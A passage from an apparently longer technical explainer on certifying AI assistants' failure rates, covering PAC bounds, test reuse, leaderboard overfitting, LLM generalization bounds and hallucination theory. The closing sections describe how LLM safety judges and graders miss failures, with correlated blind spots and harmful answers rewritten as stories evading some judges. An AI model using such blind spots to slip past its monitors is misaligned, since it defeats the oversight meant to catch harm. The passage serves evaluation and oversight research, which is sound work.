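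Researchers have since found simpler optimal learners. Høgsgaard describes Larsen's 2023 proof that bagging is also optimal. Bagging is a common method that trains each voter on a random resample of the data. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, Hanneke's learner uses roughly 1,500 voters, while Larsen's uses about 230. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that three voters trained on separate thirds of the data are enough for optimal average error, but they couldn't extend this to the high-confidence guarantee that PAC learning requires.

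These results are optimal only up to constant factors, which can be large, so they shouldn't be read as test counts. For a filter with a flat boundary on 99 features (d = 100), a target error rate of 1% and 99% confidence, the lower bounds are 309 and 456 examples. The formula that Høgsgaard gives for error-free members of H requires about 279,000.

### What happens when the class has one member

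If we set |H| = 1 in the finite-class formula, ln|H| is zero and the formula becomes

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

This is the bound for one fixed system. The two bounds come from the same argument, and the extra term ln|H| accounts for using the same data both to choose the system and to certify it.

A held-out test needs no extra cases to account for how the system was chosen, because its cases played no part in the choice. The filter with 99 features needs 459 error-free tests to certify an error rate of at most 1% at 99% confidence, however it was trained and however many other filters training could have produced. The tester doesn't need to know H, which is especially useful for language models, where the class of possible systems is enormous.

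Learning and testing are different tasks, even when the formulas agree. Hanneke points out that learning a class with one member takes no examples. In the realizable case, some member of H is perfect, so if H has only one member, the learner can return it without looking at any data. Someone testing that same function can't assume it is perfect, since that is roughly what they are testing, so they still need ln(1/δ)/ε cases.

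### Picking the best checkpoint

The bound needs the class term again whenever test results influence which system the developer releases. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during training. Suppose the pharmacy's developer has 20 checkpoints of the assistant, runs them all on the same hidden prompts, and releases one that had no failures.

Each checkpoint was fixed before the test, so H has 20 members. At δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) and ln|H| both equal ln(20), so the required number of tests doubles. To certify a failure rate of 0.1%, the developer needs 5,989 prompts instead of 2,995.

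If the developer uses only 2,995 test prompts, and all 20 checkpoints have error rates slightly above 0.1% and fail on different prompts, the chance that at least one checkpoint passes every test is about 64%. If they all fail on exactly the same prompts, the chance is still 5%. Checkpoints from one training run are probably somewhere in between. The developer usually can't prove where, but the union bound is valid however much the failures overlap.

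The main task in applying this bound is to count every candidate. H includes every system that the developer would have released if its results had been better, not just the ones in the final report. Stopping training when the test results look good also counts as a choice among checkpoints. If the developer tries every combination of five system prompts and four temperature settings on each of the 20 checkpoints, there are 400 candidates, and the requirement rises to 8,983 tests. Because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, it is much better to overcount, which adds fairly few tests, than to undercount, which can invalidate the bound.

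The developer can also divide δ unequally, as long as the split is fixed before testing. If a favourite checkpoint gets 4% and the other 19 share the remaining 1% equally, the favourite needs only 3,218 clean tests, while each of the others needs 7,546.

It is often simpler to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and certify it on another. If 1,000 prompts are enough to pick a good candidate, certifying it takes another 2,995, for a total of 3,995, and the developer can study the results on the first 1,000 as closely as they like. With 20 checkpoints, this two-stage plan produces 22,995 answers to grade, compared with 119,780 if every checkpoint is run on 5,989 prompts. Testing all the candidates on the certification prompts makes sense mainly when the developer has no good way to tell beforehand which is reliable.

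### Fixing failures and testing again

Checkpoints exist before the test, so they are easy to count, but a repaired system is created after the developer has seen the results, and its design depends on them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call this use of data *adaptive*. They note that correcting for the number of candidates is easy if the list is known and independent of the test data. The correction is harder when each candidate depends on the results of earlier tests.

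Their solution is to count possible feedback values instead of systems. Suppose the developer's next version depends on the test data only through feedback that can take at most M values. Then the developer could produce at most M versions, one for each value. By the union bound, the chance of a misleading result is at most M times what it would be for a fixed system. Feedback of k bits has at most 2^k values. At a tolerated error rate of 0.1%, each bit of feedback therefore requires 693 more tests, the same number as each bit of description length in the Occam bound.

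Suppose the developer allows for up to ten versions and wants to certify a failure rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence. The number of tests depends on what they learn between versions:

| Procedure | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| One fixed version | 2,995 |
| Fresh tests for each version | 5,296 per version, at most 52,960 |
| Same hidden tests, only "pass" or "fail" revealed, stop at the first pass | 5,296 in total |
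| Same hidden tests, only "pass" or "fail" revealed, continue after a pass | 9,922 in total |
| Same hidden tests, number of failures revealed | about 107,000 in total |

*Fresh tests.* Each version gets a tenth of δ, so it needs ln(200)/ε tests without a failure. The maximum for all ten versions is 52,960 prompts, but the developer will rarely use close to that many, because a round can end at the first failure and the unused prompts are still fresh for the next version. A version that fails 1% of the time fails after about 100 prompts on average, so nine such versions followed by a good one would use about 6,200 prompts in total. The developer can also read every failure and learn from it.

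*Pass or fail only.* Here the developer never sees the prompts or the answers, and "pass" means that there were no failures at all. Until the first pass, the feedback is always "fail", so the second version is whatever the developer would submit after one "fail", the third is whatever they would submit after two, and so on. In effect, the developer fixed the whole list of ten before the test began, so the situation is the same as with ten checkpoints. Even 1,000 versions would require only 9,899 tests.

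If the developer keeps using the same hidden tests after a pass, say to certify monthly updates, each new version can depend on the sequence of earlier passes and failures. Ten rounds then allow up to 1,023 possible versions instead of ten, which gives the figure of 9,922.

The obvious weakness of this procedure is that a developer who is told only "fail" learns almost nothing about how to improve the system. But revealing even a little more greatly increases the number of tests needed. If the tester reports how many prompts failed, each round has thousands of possible answers instead of two, and the worst-case bound for ten versions needs about 20 times as many tests.

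If the developer sees exactly which prompts failed, counting the possible test results gives no useful bound. Each of the n tests can pass or fail, so there are 2^n possible results, and for any tolerated error rate ε below 50%, this number grows faster than (1−ε)^n shrinks. The danger is real, because a developer could pass the next run just by storing an approved answer for each failing prompt.

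A more careful count of the possible repaired systems can still give a useful bound. The assistant discussed earlier failed on 12 of 3,000 prompts, then had no failures on the same set after the developer repaired it. Suppose that the developer saw only those 12 prompts, and had decided beforehand to give up if there were more than 12 failures. The repaired system then depends only on the 12 prompts, so for any fixed choice of 12, the other 2,988 are a fresh test of the system that would result. There are about 10^33 ways to choose 12 prompts from 3,000. A union bound over all of them gives an upper limit of 2.6% on the repaired system's failure rate at 95% confidence.

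The 2.6% limit is 26 times the limit for an assistant that passed all 3,000 tests without repair. It is also higher than the 0.65% limit for the unrepaired assistant, which failed 12 tests. In most cases the repair probably helped, but the bound has to allow for any repair the developer might have made, including one that fixes the 12 prompts and breaks the assistant elsewhere. If the developer also read the prompts that passed, the 2.6% limit no longer holds.

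For failure-free certification, fresh tests that stop at the first failure are usually the best choice. While the early versions are clearly bad, this approach needs only slightly more test cases than a hidden set, and it lets the developer see what failed. Reusing a hidden set is more attractive when new test cases are scarce, or when many versions have error rates close to the tolerated rate and would each use up thousands of fresh prompts before failing.

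### Public benchmarks and leaderboards

On a public benchmark, many developers repeat this process on the same cases for years. If the cases and answers are published, developers can get unlimited feedback and no bound of this kind applies. Machine-learning competitions, such as those on the website Kaggle, restrict the feedback. They publish the test inputs but hide the correct answers, and they show each competitor a score.

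Scores alone can reveal a lot about a test's answers. Suppose a test consists of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor submits 1,000 sets of random answers. About half of the sets score slightly above 50% by luck. The competitor reverses the answers in the sets that scored below 50%, then submits the majority vote of all 1,000 on each question. This submission will score about 60% on the test but will still be only 50% accurate on new questions.

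Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, found that the error of a Kaggle-style leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. They proposed a leaderboard that reveals less. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, a competitor's displayed score can improve only about 100 times.

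The proof again counts possible histories. With a one-point margin, about 1,900 bits are enough to describe everything the leaderboard has revealed after 1,000 submissions. Exact scores for the same submissions on 10,000 questions could reveal up to about 13,300 bits. Because the leaderboard with a margin reveals less, its worst-case error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions.

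This protects against the worst case, and ordinary competitors may do much less damage. When Blum and Hardt applied their method to real submissions from one Kaggle competition, its ranking was very close to Kaggle's own, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition. The danger is greater when competitors coordinate or hold several accounts, because each account receives its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound for the same method in which the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. AI laboratories that publish their scores on a shared benchmark and read each other's results resemble one competitor with many accounts.

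Dwork and colleagues designed a more general tool, called Thresholdout, for an analyst with a training set and a hidden test set. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy. If its values on the two sets are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If not, the analyst gets the test-set value with random noise added. The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique that keeps any single case from having much influence on the output. The number of checks can be exponential in the size of the test set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. Some such limit seems unavoidable. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which began this line of research, reports that for arbitrary questions, any computationally practical method needs a test set that grows roughly with the square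 root of the number of questions. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) suggests that researchers explore freely on one part of the data and use a protected part only to confirm a finding before they publish it.

These tools are better suited to ranking systems than to certifying very low failure rates. Ignoring constants, Blum and Hardt's error bound for 1,000 submissions and a million test cases is about two percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a model that is 80% accurate from one that is 85% accurate, but 20 times a tolerated failure rate of 0.1%. A hidden set that returns only "pass" or "fail" can handle the same 1,000 submissions with 9,899 cases, because the question is much narrower.

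## VC dimension and open-ended outputs

The VC dimension extends the PAC bound to infinite classes of filters and dose checkers. Language models that write free text raise several problems for learning theory, but none of them affects a test of one finished system. Free text allows far more than two outputs, the models have enormous numbers of parameters, their outputs are random, and many of the facts they need follow no pattern. The argument that the bound fails for such systems because they have no finite VC dimension confuses these problems, which undermine different parts of the theory.

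### More than two possible outputs

Shattering, which requires a class to label a set of inputs in every possible way, works well as a measure when there are two labels. But a chat assistant that writes up to 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible answers to each prompt. A class of assistants could be impossible to learn even if it produces far fewer than all the possible combinations of answers to a set of prompts, so the theory needs a weaker condition than shattering.

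The *Natarajan dimension*, which dates from the late 1980s, uses only two answers per prompt. Here, a class shatters a set of prompts if we can pick two different answers for each prompt so that, for every combination of one answer per prompt, some member of the class gives those answers. Ten prompts have 1,024 such combinations. The dimension is the size of the largest set of prompts the class shatters. With yes-or-no outputs, it equals the VC dimension.

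If the number of possible outputs is finite, a class is learnable exactly when its Natarajan dimension is finite, as *Multiclass Learnability Does Not Imply Sample Compression* (2023) explains. For about three decades, no one knew whether this also holds for unlimited outputs. *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022) proved that it does not, by constructing a class with a Natarajan dimension of 1 that no learner can learn. The paper also proved that, for any number of outputs, a class is learnable exactly when a different measure, the *Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension*, is finite.

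The DS dimension replaces "every combination" with a looser structure called a *pseudo-cube*, a finite set of answer patterns in which, for each input, every pattern has a partner that differs from it only on that input. Suppose six versions of an assistant answer two questions, the first with A, B or C and the second with 1, 2 or 3, and their answers are A1, B1, B2, C2, C3 and A3. Each version has a partner that differs only on the first question (A1 and B1, for example) and another that differs only on the second (A1 and A3). The six patterns therefore form a pseudo-cube, and the DS dimension is 2. But no two answers to the first question appear in all four combinations with two answers to the second, so the Natarajan dimension is only 1.

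Pseudo-cubes make learning hard because seeing most of the answers doesn't determine the rest. Someone who knows that the correct version answers "1" to the second question still can't tell whether it answers A or B to the first. Likewise, in a pseudo-cube with a thousand inputs, a learner who has seen the correct answers to 999 of them still has at least two candidates for the last one. If the correct pattern is a random member of the pseudo-cube, the learner will guess it wrong at least half the time.

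When the DS dimension d is finite and some member of the class is perfect, the learner that Brukhim and colleagues designed has an error rate of order d^1.5/n after n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. According to *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025), the number of examples needed is known only to lie between order d and order d^1.5. The proofs use *list learning*, in which a learner first produces a short list of answers for each input and then chooses one. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) argues that the DS dimension controls whether the correct answer gets onto the list, and the Natarajan dimension controls how hard it is to choose from the list.

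These results have a serious limitation for certification because, with unlimited outputs, a finite DS dimension guarantees only that some special learner succeeds. The bound for yes-or-no classes, by contrast, covers every member of the class that makes no errors on the sample, however the developer found it.

In a standard example, each possible system has its own secret set of prompts. It answers those prompts by printing the whole set, and all others with "none". A sensible learner guesses "none" everywhere until it sees a printed set, which identifies the correct system. This learner needs only ln(1/δ)/ε examples. But a careless learner that has seen only "none" could return the system whose secret set contains every prompt not in the sample. That system makes no errors on the sample and could be wrong on almost everything else. Developers train language models by ordinary optimisation,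 not with the special learners in these proofs, so a finite DS dimension wouldn't certify their models even if someone could calculate it.

The finite-class bound avoids this difficulty because its proof depends only on whether each candidate got each example right, not on the number of possible outputs. The bound applies to any real language model, because a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so there are finitely many possible models. The Natarajan and DS dimensions of a finite class are also finite, since neither can exceed log₂|H|. But for the systems people actually build, these finite numbers are enormous.

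### The size of the class

A model with 10^12 parameters, each stored in 8 bits, has at most 2^(8×10^12) possible parameter settings, so ln|H| is at most 8 × 10^12 × ln 2, or about 5.5 × 10^12. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the finite-class formula divides this by 0.001, so certifying the model from its training record would take about 5.5 × 10^15 examples without an error. At one example per second, that would take about 176 million years. The term for 95% confidence adds only 3,000 examples.

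Such a model would have much too little training data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts the most efficient use of computing power at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, which comes to 2 × 10^13 tokens here. Even if every token counted as an independent example and the model predicted all of them correctly, the formula would give an upper limit of about 28% on its error rate.

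This calculation is very pessimistic because it treats all settings of the parameters as equally likely results of training. Many settings compute the same function, and most produce gibberish, so training would never select them. Nobody knows how to count the models that training could realistically produce, so researchers have instead looked for error bounds that penalize some models less than others.

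### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The developer with 20 checkpoints could give a favourite checkpoint a larger share of δ, which lowered the number of tests it needed. Compression bounds extend this idea to all possible models. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a code that describes each model as a string of bits, and a model with a description of b bits gets a share of roughly δ/2^b. If the final model has a short description, the bound charges b × ln 2 in place of ln|H|. For a model that makes some errors on the n training examples, a common form is

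true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

with a small extra term to mark where each description ends. The code has to exist in advance, but the developer may search for a compressible model in any way they like.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds generalise this. The developer fixes a probability distribution over models before seeing the data (the prior) and chooses a second one afterwards (the posterior). The bound applies to the posterior, with a penalty that grows with its distance from the prior. For a single compressed model, the penalty is essentially the model's description length.

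Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if random guessing would satisfy it. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. They had to solve two problems besides the models' size. First, the tokens in a text depend on each other, so the researchers treated whole documents as the independent examples. Second, the usual score for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. This score has no maximum, so a single bad prediction could outweigh all the others. The researchers capped the score by mixing a small uniform probability over the vocabulary into every prediction.

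A dataset has many fewer documents than tokens, so the models had to be extremely compressible, and the one with the best bound wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens instead. They used a mathematical result for sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens available, they could obtain useful bounds for ordinary published models after rounding each parameter to about 2 bits:

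| Model | Wrong next token, at most | Bits per token, at most |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 47.50% | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion parameters | 47.85% | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | 58.26% | 6.39 |
| Random guessing | 99.99% | 14.97 |

The largest model has the worst bound because its description is longest. At exactly 2 bits per parameter, the square-root term adds about 6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

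The quantity these bounds limit is very different from an assistant's failure rate. Any next token that differs from the original text counts as wrong, so a harmless synonym is an error and an accurate copy of a dangerous instruction is a success. The 2024 bound limits the average error if someone redrew each next token in the dataset after the same preceding text, but it gives no guarantee for new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity is still informative, since an approximation of it tracks how well GPT-2 models of different sizes do on other tasks.

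Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level method by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. In a typical example, the observed loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and they bound the gap between true and observed loss at about 1.8, so the bound on the true loss is about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing evenly among about 7 tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45, compared with 50,000 for random guessing. Their bound on the gap shrinks predictably as models grow, provided that the training data grow in proportion. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts a model's tens of thousands of active internal features instead of its parameters. Its bound for Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, is 13.60 bits, against 17.97 for random guessing. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is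 14.84 bits against 15.62, which is barely non-vacuous.

The newest result comes much closer to bounding a failure rate. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies models that learn from a program that checks their answers, for instance by running code against tests. It bounds the share of complete answers that pass the check, which is one minus the failure rate.

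They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a published model with four billion parameters, and compressed only the changes they made to it. They first trained a large set of changes, called an adapter, without worrying about its size. They then trained a much smaller adapter, with 3,984 adjustable numbers, to imitate the result, and rounded each number to one of five values. The final adapters take between 3,426 and 7,987 bits to describe. This includes 4 bits for picking the best of ten rounding schemes, counted the same way as a choice among checkpoints. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

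The mathematics adapter has 7,726 bits and was trained on 456,285 problems, so its description length adds about 9 points to the penalty. Measuring accuracy on a random subset of 4,096 problems adds another 2 points.

A gap of 11 points is small enough to show that a model learned something general, but far too large to certify a failure rate of 0.1%. Even if the mathematics adapter had made no errors, the bound for error-free records would require about 5.4 million training problems to certify that rate. The calculation also adds nothing to the bound for the original model, which is valid only if its developers built it without using the same problems. That would be hard to check, and many of these problems come from public collections, so the developers may well have trained on some of them. Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that such extreme compression works for models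 much larger than four billion parameters.

### Random outputs and several right answers

PAC theorems concern functions, which always return the same output for the same input. A language model usually doesn't, because it picks each token at random. It scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the *softmax*, and draws the next token according to those probabilities.

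Zhu and colleagues deal with this by making the randomness part of the test case. If we add independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total, we pick each token with exactly its softmax probability. We can therefore draw all the noise before running the model and treat the prompt and the noise together as one input. The model is then an ordinary function of that input, and its true failure rate p is the probability of failure over random prompts and random noise.

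The softmax also undermines the assumption that some member of the class is perfect. It gives each token a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and an exponential is never zero. Apart from rounding in the computer, the model therefore gives every possible string some probability, including dangerous ones, so p is not exactly zero. If a dangerous answer has 200 tokens, and the model gives each a probability of at least one in a million, the answer has a probability of at least 10^−1,200. Nobody will ever see an answer whose probability is close to that minimum.

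Many developers truncate the sampling, so the model can choose only among its most probable tokens. This can make some strings impossible, but not necessarily the failures. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong dose 60% of the time when a customer asks a certain question. If the developer makes it always choose the most probable answer, it will give the wrong dose every time. The same setting would remove the failure for a question where the wrong dose has a probability of 40%.

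A class can also lack a perfect member because its models are too simple. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. Such a model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same prompt beginning with "He" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must treat them identically. If they are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

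Many prompts also have more than one right answer. The multiclass theorems assume each input has one correct label and count any other output as an error. But a customer who asks about the side effects of ibuprofen could get any of thousands of acceptable answers. Kalai and colleagues describe this better by dividing the possible responses to each prompt into valid ones and errors.

When no perfect member exists, the learning guarantee weakens, but a certificate based on an error-free record still holds. For example, an imperfect assistant with a p of one in 100,000 passes 2,995 tests in a row about 97% of the time, and the resulting claim that p is at most 0.1% is true.

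### Facts that follow no pattern

Suppose the pharmacy assistant needs to know the telephone number of every branch. The numbers follow no pattern, so learning 900 of them doesn't help it predict the next one. In VC theory's terms, the class of possible telephone directories shatters every set of branches. More parameters won't help either, because the missing number isn't in the data.

Kalai and colleagues use this kind of ignorance to explain *hallucinations*, plausible false statements by language models. They consider base models, which have been trained only to imitate a large body of text. Their main result connects generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid.

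To turn a generator into a judge, count the possible errors, |E|, and call a statement valid if the generator gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then test this judge on a mixture that is half valid statements from the training distribution and half errors picked uniformly at random. The theorem is

generator's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − calibration gap

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability that the generator gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of real text that they make up.

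The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting an error. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, but the generator produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The second is rejecting a valid statement because the generator gives it too little probability. A well-calibrated generator still gives the statements below the threshold about as much probability in total as real text does. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since the generator gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must fall on errors.

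With prompts included, the formula divides the largest number of valid answers for any prompt by the smallest number of wrong answers for any prompt. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so this ratio is about 0.5%. If the judge errs on 10% of cases and the calibration gap is one percentage point, the generator must err on at least 20% − 0.5% − 1%, or about 18.5%.

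For facts without a pattern, the error rate depends on how much the training data leave out. This can be estimated from the data alone with the *Good–Turing estimate*, which goes back to Alan Turing. The probability that the next case is missing from the sample is roughly the share of the sample made up of cases that appear exactly once. Suppose the pharmacy has a log of 10,000 questions, each about one medicine, and 1,200 of them concern a medicine that appears nowhere else in the log. Then about 12% of future questions will be about medicines that aren't in the log.

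This works because the questions are independent draws from one distribution, so a question removed at random from the log can stand in for a new one. Its medicine is absent from the remaining 9,999 questions if that medicine appeared exactly once in the log, which happens 12% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get about 20% of birthday questions wrong. For 100 million training examples, they prove that the error rate is at least 18.0% with 99% probability, and they describe a method that achieves about 20.1% or less. The model may correctly remember the birthdays it saw once, which are used only to estimate how many others it never saw.

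This result doesn't prove that every deployed assistant must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would make no such errors, though it would be a badly calibrated model of ordinary text. Later stages of training can also move a model away from calibration. The failure rule therefore matters a lot for a certificate, because an assistant that always says "I don't know" will have a perfect record if that answer counts as a pass.

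Arbitrary facts are another reason to distrust an error-free training record, but they don't invalidate a fresh test. If the 3,000 prompts in a test are all different, the Good–Turing estimate suggests that almost every future prompt will be untested. The 0.1% bound still holds, because each test prompt was just as new to the assistant when the developer drew it.

### Theories of generation

Some theorists have studied what it takes to generate valid text rather than to make predictions. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan consider a list of possible languages, each an infinite set of valid strings. An opponent secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the generator must produce a string from the same language that has not yet been revealed. They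 proved that for every such list, even an infinite one, some generator makes only finitely many mistakes.

Generating valid examples from a language can be much easier than identifying the language. Suppose each language consists of all multiples of some whole number. After seeing 12, the generator doesn't know whether the opponent chose multiples of 2, 3, 12 or another divisor of 12, but 24 is valid in every case. But if the language is the even numbers, a generator that keeps to multiples of 12 will miss most of it. Kalai and colleagues describe this work and later results as showing a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output.

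The guarantee includes no failure rate and no distribution of prompts. The generator may make any number of mistakes before its last one, and a developer could never know whether the assistant had already reached that point.

Li, Raman and Tewari, in *Generation through the Lens of Learning Theory* (2024), studied when a fixed number of examples is enough for a generator to produce only valid new strings. Their *closure dimension* is the size of the largest set of distinct examples for which the languages containing all of them share only finitely many strings, so that the generator can run out of new strings that are certain to be valid. If this dimension is finite, every output is valid after a known number of distinct examples. They also showed that some classes allow generation but not PAC learning, and others the reverse, so the VC dimension doesn't determine whether generation is possible.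 Their guarantee of valid outputs would be stronger than a certificate of a low error rate if its assumptions held, because it rules out all later errors. But it requires error-free examples and a class that is certain to include the true language, and nobody can write down such a class for "safe and accurate answers to customers".

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi et al., 2025) stays closer to the PAC framework. It studies rules that produce one token at a time, feed each token back in as input, and give the last token as the answer. For a finite class of such rules, the number of examples needed grows with ln|H| and doesn't depend on how many steps a rule takes, because each rule still defines one function from prompts to answers. If the developer knows only the VC dimension and sees only the final answers, the number needed can grow in proportion to the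 number of steps. The theory limits an error rate, but it assumes that some deterministic rule in the class gives every correct answer. For a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters, ln|H| is as large as before.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, want to replace the language model with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. This is a machine with a finite number of states that gives each string a numerical weight. Their proposed test uses sampled outputs to check whether a model's distribution is close to that of an automaton. If it is, the two can't differ much in how often they produce forbidden strings, and someone could analyse the automaton mathematically. This might eventually support a failure-rate claim, but their method for turning a language model into an automaton covers only single-layer models.

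Agarwal and colleagues point out that a tester who doesn't know the model's internals may have to try every possible prompt to check a claim about all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token prompts.

### Pass or fail

A claim about a failure rate doesn't require VC dimension. Once the model, its instructions and its sampling settings are fixed, and a grader marks each output as pass or fail, every test is a trial with failure probability p. This holds regardless of how long the output is, how many other answers would have been acceptable, or whether the system learned a rule or memorised answers.

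The class term is zero, as it is for any fixed system, and the single pass-or-fail function has VC dimension zero. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of their bound that has no description-length term, for a model that the developer chose without using the test set. With 4,096 fresh problems and 64 answers to each, the penalty in this version is about 2.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Their training-set bound for mathematics has a penalty of about 11 percentage points, even with more than 100 times as many problems.

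For the trillion-parameter model, certifying a failure rate of 0.1% takes 5.5 × 10^15 examples from the training record but only 2,995 independent tests without a failure. The number of tests is the same for any size of model, as long as the grader recognises failures.

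## What happens when the grader misses failures

If the grader misses some failures, the record can be clean even though the system failed some tests. The bound for a clean record still holds, but it limits the rate at which the grader flags failures. To bound the true failure rate p, the developer also needs to know the grader's *sensitivity* s, the share of real failures it catches.

On any one test, the probability that the system fails and the grader catches it is s·p. The grader may also flag some good outputs by mistake, so the probability of a flag is at least s·p, and the probability of no flags in n tests is at most (1−s·p)^n. Setting this equal to δ and using the same approximation as before gives the upper bound

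p ≤ ln(1/δ)/(s·n)

If the grader of the pharmacy assistant's 3,000 clean tests catches 60% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%, the same as for 1,800 clean tests with a perfect grader. Certifying 0.1% with this grader takes 4,992 clean tests instead of 2,995.

False alarms make a clean record hard to get, but they don't weaken the bound. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers will flag about 30 of 3,000 answers from a perfect assistant. The developer can have a person review the flagged answers and clear the false alarms. If the reviewer sometimes clears a real failure too, s must be the share of failures that both the grader and the reviewer catch.

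### Estimating the share that the grader catches

To estimate s, a developer can give the grader outputs known to be failures. If it catches 60 out of 100, the best estimate of s is 60%, but the true value could well be lower. The certificate therefore needs a lower confidence bound on s, which the Clopper–Pearson method also provides.

The certificate can now be wrong because the grader caught an unusually large share of the known failures by chance, or because the test found no failures by chance. By the union bound, the total chance of error is at most δ if these two chances add up to no more than δ. At 95% confidence, the developer could allow 2.5% for each. Catching 60 of 100 known failures then supports an s of at least 49.7%, and the limit on p is ln(40)/(0.497 × 3,000), or 0.25%. Allowing 0.5% for s and 4.5% for the test lowers the limit to 0.22%, provided that the developer fixes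 this split in advance. If the grader had caught 600 of 1,000 known failures, the same split would give 0.18%.

All this assumes that the known failures are a random sample of the failures the assistant makes, and such a sample is hard to collect when failures are rare. If p is 0.1%, collecting 100 real failures takes about 100,000 answers and a grader that misses nothing, and a developer who had that grader wouldn't need the imperfect one.

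To measure what share of failures a grader catches, developers plant failures, for example by multiplying the dose in a correct answer by ten, or reuse failures from earlier versions of the system. A grader might catch every planted overdose and still miss answers that fail to mention a dangerous interaction between two medicines. The grader's own past flags are the worst source of known failures, because its measured catch rate on them would be close to 100% however many other failures it had missed.

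### Misses that cluster in one kind of failure

Two hypothetical graders each catch 60 of the 100 known failures. One misses failures at random, so a second, independent run would raise the share it catches to about 84%. The other catches all 60 wrong doses but none of the 40 missing interaction warnings, so running it again would catch nothing new.

The figure of 60% for the second grader is also correct only for that mix of failures. If the assistant's real failures are all missing warnings, s is zero and the formula gives no limit. If such an assistant left out a necessary warning in 5% of its answers, the grader would find no failures in 3,000 tests, or in three million.

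A developer who doesn't know the mix of failures can use the lowest s for any kind of failure instead of the average. The bound then holds for every mix of those kinds. But the developer needs enough known failures of each kind to measure s, and can't measure it for a kind that nobody has thought of.

Using several graders helps if they have different blind spots. If nine graders each caught 60% of failures and missed the rest independently, all nine would miss only about one failure in 3,800. But language models are far from independent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a finding that nine leading models from seven families, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. A certificate needs the rate at which all nine miss the same failure, and we can't calculate that from this figure.

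Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. One reason, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. The paper recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades. The problem may be getting worse, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

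### How often graders miss failures in practice

Measured miss rates range from under 2% to 70%, depending on the grader and the outputs. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, gave four safety judges 100 answers, of which a majority of three human annotators had labelled 50 as harmful. They then had another model rewrite the answers in different styles. A human annotator who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, but some of the judges did much worse on answers rewritten as stories:

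| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original style | Harmful answers missed, story style |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |
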